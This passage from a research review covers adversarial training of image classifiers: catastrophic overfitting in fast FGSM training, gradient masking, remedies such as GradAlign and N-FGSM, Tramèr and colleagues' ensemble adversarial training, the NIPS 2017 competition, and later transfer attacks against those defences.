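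Researchers disagree about why the changes helped. Wong and colleagues pointed out that R+FGSM changes each pixel only by −ε, 0 or +ε, so a network can learn to resist only those values. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tested this by training on PGD examples after forcing every pixel change to −ε or +ε. The network reached 50.64% accuracy, about the same as with ordinary PGD training (50.48%), so a lack of variety in the pixel changes is not enough to cause the failure.

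They argued that the random start helps mainly by making the perturbation smaller, because a linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. With a step of 10, clipping and partial cancellation leave a typical change of about 7 per pixel. So they trained with plain FGSM, no randomness and a step of 7. Accuracy under PGD was 45.35%, compared with 45.60% for the random start and 36.35% for plain FGSM with the full step of 8. (They stopped all three runs early, before any collapse.)

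This explanation is convincing for CIFAR-10 but does not account for the MNIST results. By their formula, the version that worked on MNIST has a root-mean-square change of about 0.82ε. R+FGSM has a smaller change, 0.71ε, because it leaves about half the pixels unchanged, yet it failed on many seeds. The distribution of the random start apparently mattered on MNIST as well.

The random start also works only up to a limited perturbation budget. In tests by Andriushchenko and Flammarion on CIFAR-10, it raised the largest workable budget from 6 to 9, but at 10 accuracy under PGD was again 0%. On ImageNet, Wong and colleagues reported accuracy under PGD of 43% at a budget of 2 and 30% at 4. Both budgets are far below the 16 used in 2017.

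### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong and colleagues noticed that in the failed runs, the network first became fairly robust, and then its accuracy under PGD fell to zero within a couple of epochs (passes through the training data). They named this catastrophic overfitting. The 2017 experiments covered only finished networks, so they could not have shown this collapse.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked one such collapse on CIFAR-10 and observed the symptoms known from 2017 as they appeared. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Gradient alignment, the cosine similarity between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the perturbation budget, fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch, and the FGSM and PGD perturbations stopped pointing in the same direction.

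Their smallest example was a network with one layer and four filters. During training, one filter became an edge detector that greatly amplified small noise. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. The 2017 argument depended on the family of models being highly flexible, but evidently a very simple network can mask its gradients too.

More recent work describes the bending in more detail. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) took a network that had collapsed during training with a fixed step of 8 and attacked it with FGSM steps of other sizes. Its accuracy was high at a step of 6 but dropped sharply at 2, so there were errors along the FGSM direction itself, between the image and the point the network had been trained to resist. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) describes the same distortion. Work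 in 2017 emphasized gradients that pointed the wrong way, and these results show that a step in a usable direction can also overshoot the errors.

In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) saved a network's weights every 100 batches during the collapse. Between two successive saves, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%, and the cosine similarity between the training attack and PGD fell from 0.82 to 0.00. Pan calls the end state "textbook gradient masking". A three-step attack with small steps would have missed the failure, because accuracy under that attack rose to 86%.

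For his other main result, Pan moved the weights in a straight line from a running average, which was still robust, to the collapsed network. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level along the whole path and was no lower at the end, although most of the robustness had gone. This suggests that the network drifts into the masked state because the training loss is almost the same there as in the robust state. That is compatible with the formal claim of 2017 that both solutions can have an equally low loss. It fits the comparison with reward hacking less well, because masking that does not lower the loss does not exploit the objective.

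The flat path may partly reflect Pan's set-up. He used the training protocol from *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026), which includes strong label smoothing. This technique discourages confident answers and so compresses differences in loss. In the collapse that Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded, accuracy under FGSM doubled, which one would expect to lower the training loss considerably.

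In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer a competing explanation. They compare the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that a network has learned to associate with a particular label. On this view, the FGSM perturbation carries information about the correct class, and the network uses it to classify the image. One of their collapsed networks classified 76.62% of FGSM examples correctly and none of the PGD examples. In related work, *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (2022) reports that adding a simple, label-linked pattern to ordinary images causes the collapse at smaller perturbation budgets.

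The backdoor explanation probably accounts for less of the original ImageNet result. Kurakin and colleagues chose Step-LL to avoid leaking the correct label through the perturbation. The defended Inception v3 also made more errors on Step-LL examples than on unaltered images, whereas a network that could infer the label from the perturbation should make fewer.

Later work supports the 2017 diagnosis that a failed network's loss is curved near the data and that single-step attacks on it are weak, but not the broader conclusion that single-step training always causes this failure. The outcome depends on the perturbation budget, the step size, the random start and when training stops. Researchers still do not agree on what triggers the collapse.

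### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Wong and colleagues checked accuracy under PGD on one small batch during training and stopped when it dropped, which left plain FGSM training with 38.86% instead of zero. Stopping early also lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 14 points. Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed GradAlign, which adds a penalty when gradients at nearby points point in different directions. It prevented the collapse on CIFAR-10 even at a budget of 32, but made FGSM training about three times slower.

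Later methods need less computation. N-FGSM, from *Make Some Noise* (2022), adds stronger noise to the image and treats it as part of the training data instead of part of the attack. Teymourian and colleagues compare two gradients that training already computes, and shorten the attack step when the two are inconsistent. In one run, this comparison began to show a problem about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated.

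Pan and Yao compared more than twenty methods under identical conditions. The table shows some of their CIFAR-10 results under AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks. NuAT penalizes differences between a network's outputs on clean and perturbed images.

| Training method | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 37.3% | 33 minutes |
| FGSM with random start | 43.1% | 32 minutes |
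| N-FGSM | 47.8% | 32 minutes |
| GradAlign | 48.0% | 94 minutes |
| NuAT | 50.1% | 49 minutes |
| PGD | 44.3% | 116 minutes |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.5% | 117 minutes |

The best single-step methods beat ordinary PGD training by a wide margin and came within half a point of PGD with weight averaging, in less than half the time. But the benchmark keeps each run's most robust checkpoint, so a method can score well even if its runs later collapse, which is how plain FGSM reached 37.3%.

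Pan dealt with the collapse by resetting the weights to their running average whenever robustness on held-out images dropped. With the resets, none of his CIFAR-10 runs collapsed, compared with half without them, and accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.45%. The resets did not work for plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifts as well.

Starting from a pretrained network may also make FGSM training more stable. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) reports that FGSM fine-tuning of a small part of a pretrained network stayed stable at budgets below 16 or 24, depending on which part was tuned, while a network trained from scratch on the same images collapsed at 8. The two networks had different architectures, so pretraining may not explain the whole difference.

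### Masking by design

In early 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, all from the same ICLR conference that had accepted *Ensemble Adversarial Training*. They found that seven relied on what they called obfuscated gradients, and they defeated six of those completely and one partially. Some defences, for example, included a step with no usable derivative, so the attackers substituted a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Others made random changes to the input, so the attackers averaged the gradient over many of those changes.

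Athalye and colleagues did not include ensemble adversarial training among the nine defences because Tramèr and colleagues claimed only black-box security for it. The Athalye results are therefore not evidence for or against it. Athalye and colleagues did cite the paper for showing that a network can learn during training to make its gradients point the wrong way, but they reserved the term "obfuscated gradients" for defences whose design makes the gradients useless.

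A multi-step attack was enough to reveal Inception v3's weakness, but the obfuscated defences had appeared to withstand such attacks, so Athalye and colleagues listed other warning signs to look for when testing a defence. One is a black-box attack that succeeds more often than a white-box one, as happened with Inception v3. Another is a single-step attack that succeeds more often than a multi-step one.

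Gradient masking still makes some defences look more robust than they are. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) calls it one of the most common reasons why a defence seems to work and later breaks. Two existing tests would have given strong evidence that masking had made the original evaluation of this defence untrustworthy.

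## Ensemble adversarial training in its authors' tests, an open competition and later attacks

Gradient masking can arise because the network being trained supplies the gradients for the attacks it has to resist. Ensemble adversarial training generates some of the training examples from other, fixed networks. Training cannot weaken these examples, so the network can lower its loss on them only by classifying them correctly.

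### How the method works

For each batch of ImageNet photographs, Tramèr and colleagues did the following:

1. They picked a source at random, which was either the network in training or one of two or three fixed networks.
2. They used the source's gradients to turn half of the images in the batch into Step-LL examples.
3. They trained the network on the whole batch, altered and unaltered images together, with the correct labels.

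The method depends on transfer. If examples made on one network often fool another, a fixed network's examples can reasonably stand in for the worst perturbation in the adversarial training formula. The network in training could still mask its own gradients, but that would not lower its loss on examples from the fixed networks.

The researchers trained three ImageNet networks with ensemble adversarial training, and later papers still use the networks' names. Inc-v3ens3 is an Inception v3 trained on adversarial examples from itself, a standard Inception v3 and a 50-layer ResNet. Inc-v3ens4 also learned from a standard Inception ResNet v2. IncRes-v2ens is an Inception ResNet v2 trained on examples from itself, a standard Inception v3 and a standard Inception ResNet v2. The number in a name is the number of sources, including the network itself. Each of the three is a single network, although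 *ViT-EnsembleAttack* (2025) describes the first two as ensembles of three and four adversarially trained networks.

Ensemble adversarial training can take less computation per batch than ordinary single-step adversarial training, because a developer can compute the fixed networks' gradients once for the whole training set and reuse them. With two fixed networks, only about one batch in three then needs a new attack gradient. Tramèr and his co-authors did not store the gradients, and had to halve the batch size to 16 to fit all the networks in memory. Ensemble training of their Inception v3 models took 280 passes through the training data, compared with 187 for ordinary single-step adversarial training.

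### What the bound covers

Robustness to the fixed networks' examples is useful only if it extends to attacks that the network has not met. To argue that it does, the researchers borrowed a result from domain adaptation, the study of models that learn from several sources of data and then have to work on a different one. Here the sources are the training attacks, and the new data come from a future attack. With probability at least 1 − δ,

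loss on the future attack ≤ loss on the training attacks + discrepancy + 2R_N + O(√(ln(1/δ)/N))

N is the number of training examples, and R_N measures how easily models of this type can fit random noise. The last two terms shrink as N grows, so with enough data the discrepancy is what matters.

Two models of the type being trained may give the same answer at one rate on examples from a training attack and at another rate on examples from the future attack. The discrepancy is the largest difference between these rates for any pair of models, averaged over the training attacks. Roughly, it is small if models that resist the training attacks better than others also resist the future attack better.

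The bound therefore applies only to attacks that resemble the training attacks or, as Tramèr and colleagues put it informally, are not "much stronger" on average. The stronger attacks that came later fall outside the theorem, so they do not contradict it. The theorem also gives a defender little practical assurance, because nobody can measure the discrepancy for an attack that does not exist yet. Deep networks are so flexible that some pair of them may agree almost always on one set of images and rarely on another, in which case the discrepancy could be close to 1 and the bound would be useless. The researchers said that stronger guarantees seemed out of reach for ImageNet and relied on experiments instead.

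### Tests on held-out networks

Tramèr and his coauthors attacked each network with examples made on three networks not used in its training: an Inception v4, a 50-layer ResNet of an earlier design and a 101-layer ResNet. They applied five attack methods to each of the three and to all three together, which gave 20 transfer attacks. The last column of the table shows the highest error rate from any of these attacks, with a budget of 16.

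| Network | Unaltered images | White-box Step-LL | Worst transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, standard | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3, single-step adversarial training | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inc-v3ens3 | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inc-v3ens4 | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, standard | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, single-step adversarial training | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
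| IncRes-v2ens | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

For Inception ResNet v2, ordinary single-step adversarial training lowered the highest error rate under transferred attacks from 44.4% to 34.5%, and ensemble adversarial training lowered it further to 27.0%. The ensemble method slightly raised the error rate on unaltered images, to 20.2%, and the strongest of the 20 attacks added less than seven percentage points to that.

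With a third fixed source model, Inc-v3ens4 did only 0.6 points better than Inc-v3ens3 against transferred examples. It did 13 points worse against white-box Step-LL because fewer of its training examples came from its own gradients. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the method works mainly by separating the attack from the network being trained, and that variety among the sources adds little.

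Gradient masking also decreased. On IncRes-v2ens, the loss from Step-LL was 14% of the loss from a multi-step attack, compared with 8% after ordinary single-step training and 17% with no defence. A two-step attack was again stronger than a single step from a random start, as expected for a network with useful gradients.

Useful gradients also help an attacker who has the network's parameters. White-box multi-step attacks and R+Step-LL defeated the new networks about as easily as the old ones, so the defence could only work against black-box attackers. The black-box tests were incomplete too, because the attackers sent no queries to the target. Tramèr and his co-authors acknowledge that an attacker who can see the target's confidence scores could estimate its gradients from them and then apply R+FGSM. The held-out networks were also closely related to the training sources.

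The strongest of the 20 attacks were single-step FGSM attacks, because the multi-step examples transferred poorly. Attacking all three held-out networks together did not help. The 27.0% therefore mainly measures resistance to transferred single-step examples, which were close to what the network had trained on. A multi-step attack that transferred well would be a much harder test.

### The NIPS 2017 competition

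Google Brain ran a competition on adversarial examples in 2017 in connection with NIPS, a major machine-learning conference. Kurakin and Goodfellow, who had co-written *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, were among the organisers. In their report, *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) argue that it is not enough for researchers to test their own defence on attacks they prepared in advance. The competition was meant to give independent attackers a reason to win.

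Competitors submitted programs that either altered images or classified them, and the organisers ran every attack against every defence. Attackers could not query the defences. For each group of 100 images, the organisers drew a budget of 4, 8, 12 or 16 at random. They collected new photographs, labelled them with an existing ImageNet classifier and checked the labels by hand. This procedure favours images that are easy to classify, and IncRes-v2ens, which the organisers included as a baseline, classified 97.9% of the unaltered images correctly.

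IncRes-v2ens came first among 70 defences in the first development round on 1 August, scoring 95.3% to the runner-up's 89.9%. The organisers' connection to the model probably made little difference, since other teams wrote most of the attacks and the scoring was automatic. But those teams had had only about a month to work on their attacks.

After that round, Tramèr and his co-authors published the network's parameters, so competitors could compute attacks from its gradients. The network ranked 56th in the organisers' table for the final round, which used 5,000 previously unseen images.

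| Defence | Rank | Average accuracy | Accuracy against its worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSAIL: removes noise before classifying | 1 | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| iyswim: random resizing and padding, then IncRes-v2ens | 2 | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| Rafael Moraes: random changes, then IncRes-v2ens | 24 | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| IncRes-v2ens alone | 56 | 77.3% | 1.9% |

The ranking used average accuracy over all attacks, including many weak entries and targeted attacks, which try to produce one particular wrong label and rarely succeeded. The last column shows the lowest accuracy that any single attack produced, which the organisers calculated only after the competition. It is a better guide to security because a real attacker would choose whichever attack worked best.

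The 1.9% presumably came from an attack aimed at the published network, and it confirms that the defence depended on keeping the parameters secret. The fall in the average from 95.3% to 77.3% is harder to interpret because the attacks improved and the images changed between the rounds.

Moraes randomly changed each image before passing it to the same network, which raised the worst-case score from 1.9% to 53.6%. Tramèr and colleagues pointed out that entries built on their network did better in the worst case than the overall winner. This is weak evidence for ensemble adversarial training, since the network alone scored far lower than the winner in the worst case. The random changes probably helped by disturbing perturbations tuned to exact pixel values. The attackers also could not prepare for this particular entry. If they had known about the random changes, they could have averaged the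 gradient over many of them, as Athalye and colleagues soon did against other randomised defences.

### Better transfer attacks

Team TSAIL, from Tsinghua University, won both attack tracks as well. Its method addressed the weakness that had made the 2017 tests too easy, namely that multi-step examples overfit to their source network. It adds momentum to I-FGSM:

g_{t+1} = μ · g_t + ∇ₓL / ‖∇ₓL‖₁

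x_{t+1} = x_t + α · sign(g_{t+1})

Each step of size α follows g, a running total of past gradients scaled to the same size, and μ controls how much of the earlier total carries over. Directions that persist from step to step therefore build up, while one that appears in a single gradient has little influence. Kurakin and colleagues write in the competition report that this steadies the attack and helps it avoid solutions that work only on the source model. The attack fooled defences 78.2% of the time on average. The organisers' FGSM baseline scored 34.6% and came 44th, although FGSM had been the strongest kind of attack in the defence's own evaluation.

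Researchers, including some members of TSAIL, later found further ways to stop an attack from overfitting. Input diversity randomly resizes and pads the image before each gradient computation, so the perturbation has to work on many versions of it. With translation invariance, the attacker looks for a perturbation that works on shifted copies of the image, and can approximate this by blurring the gradient. Dongxian Wu and colleagues gave more weight to the gradients that flow through skip connections, the paths in a residual network that carry information around a layer unchanged. By 2020 their attack had cut the accuracy of IncRes-v2ens to 22% at a budget of 16, compared with 73% in the worst of the original tests.

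Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared more than a hundred transfer attacks under the same conditions. They tested TSAIL's denoiser, the winning defence from 2017, but not the ensemble-trained networks. The table shows error rates for examples made on a ResNet-50 with a budget of 16. The last column gives the rates for a network that Wong and colleagues trained with their random-start version of single-step training.

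| Attack | Standard Inception v3 | TSAIL's denoiser | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 32.8% | 8.8% | 40.0% |
| I-FGSM | 17.7% | 5.9% | 39.7% |
| I-FGSM with momentum | 37.4% | 17.9% | 40.6% |
| Momentum and translation invariance | 38.9% | 25.4% | 41.7% |
| Momentum and input diversity | 57.1% | 42.0% | 41.4% |
| OPS | 98.7% | 98.1% | 60.9% |

OPS, the strongest attack in the comparison, combines image transformations with random perturbations when it computes the gradient. Better attacks raised the denoiser's error rate from 5.9% to 98.1%. TSAIL had trained it to remove FGSM and I-FGSM noise made on a range of networks, so it too depended on future attacks resembling those it was trained on. The adversarially trained network has the highest error rate against the old attacks, probably because it makes many mistakes on unaltered images, which this measure also counts.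 Eight years of progress in attacks raised its error rate by about 21 points, compared with about 92 for the denoiser.

Researchers still use the ensemble-trained networks, now mainly as targets for demonstrating new attacks. All three appear in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (2025) and in *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026), which calls them "robust ensembles". In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability Against Defenses via Multi-Scale Transformation* (2025), Guo, Wan and colleagues averaged gradients over seven versions of each image at different resolutions. In their comparison of single methods, success rates against IncRes-v2ens ranged from 9.4% for input diversity, with Inception v3 as the source model, to 56.0% for their own method, with Inception ResNet v2 as the source model.

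IncRes-v2ens had been trained on examples from both of those designs. This training had made it resistant to single-step perturbations from these sources, but not safe from other perturbations made on them. IncRes-v2ens was still harder to fool than the two ensemble-trained Inception v3 networks in all these comparisons, as it had been in 2017. But a high success rate against a defence from 2017 is weak evidence of how well an attack would do against the best current defences.

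### From "strong" to "stronger"

In the January 2018 abstract, Tramèr and colleagues wrote that their method gave models "strong robustness to black-box attacks", and the conference's page for the paper still has that wording. In the current version, they write "stronger robustness" and add that later attacks transferred much better and reduced the models' accuracy. They also specify that they tested against "non-interactive" black-box attackers, who send no queries. The earlier version defined black-box attackers as ones who interact with a model's prediction interface, but the ImageNet experiments did not test such attackers.

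In April 2020, Tramèr and colleagues added a note reporting the 22% figure and saying that multi-step adversarial training, which had by then worked on ImageNet, superseded their results. They cited 2019 work by Cihang Xie and colleagues, whose networks they described as having plausible robustness to white-box attacks. Xie's team had come second in the competition. Tramèr and colleagues called multi-step training the best available approach against black-box attackers too, but maintained that ensemble adversarial training still gave some protection against the newer attacks.

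The difference between 2018 and 2020 is therefore mostly one of scope. The original measurements still hold, as does the finding that examples from fixed networks help more than a network's own examples alone. The description "strong" was based on attacks that competitors had surpassed before the conference.

Robust training on ImageNet has since improved, though researchers usually report results at a much smaller budget. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested publicly available networks from RobustBench, a leaderboard of robust models, on 1,000 images with a budget of 4. A network with 50 million parameters, not the most robust in the study, classified 75.0% of unaltered images correctly and 53.6% under AutoAttack. An older one scored 70.5% and 40.0%. IncRes-v2ens did far worse against white-box attacks at its budget of 16, but attacks with a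 budget of 4 are much easier to defend against. These results do not show how the newer networks would do against white-box attacks at 16.

Robust networks may also help attackers, because adversarial examples made on them can transfer better than those made on standard networks. *Defense That Attacks* therefore recommends that evaluations also measure how well examples made on a defended model fool other models. Tramèr and colleagues' main ImageNet tests used only undefended networks as held-out sources, which was reasonable when adversarial training made a network's examples transfer less well. Today, a test of a black-box defence would also need robust sources.

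### How Tramèr judged later defences

The 2017 paper advised researchers to test every defence with both white-box and black-box attacks. In later work, Tramèr called for more thorough testing. In 2024 he and several co-authors re-examined a newer defence that had scored well under AutoAttack, which combines white-box and black-box methods. They designed an attack specifically for that defence and reduced its accuracy to 11% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes.

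They had some reasons to expect the defence to hold. Its reported robustness was high but believable, and unrestricted attacks on it produced images with recognisable features of the target class, which usually suggests that the gradients are useful. But gradient masking had misled the original evaluation. Tramèr and his co-authors observed that attacks had eventually broken all defences supported by experiments rather than proof, except those based on adversarial training.
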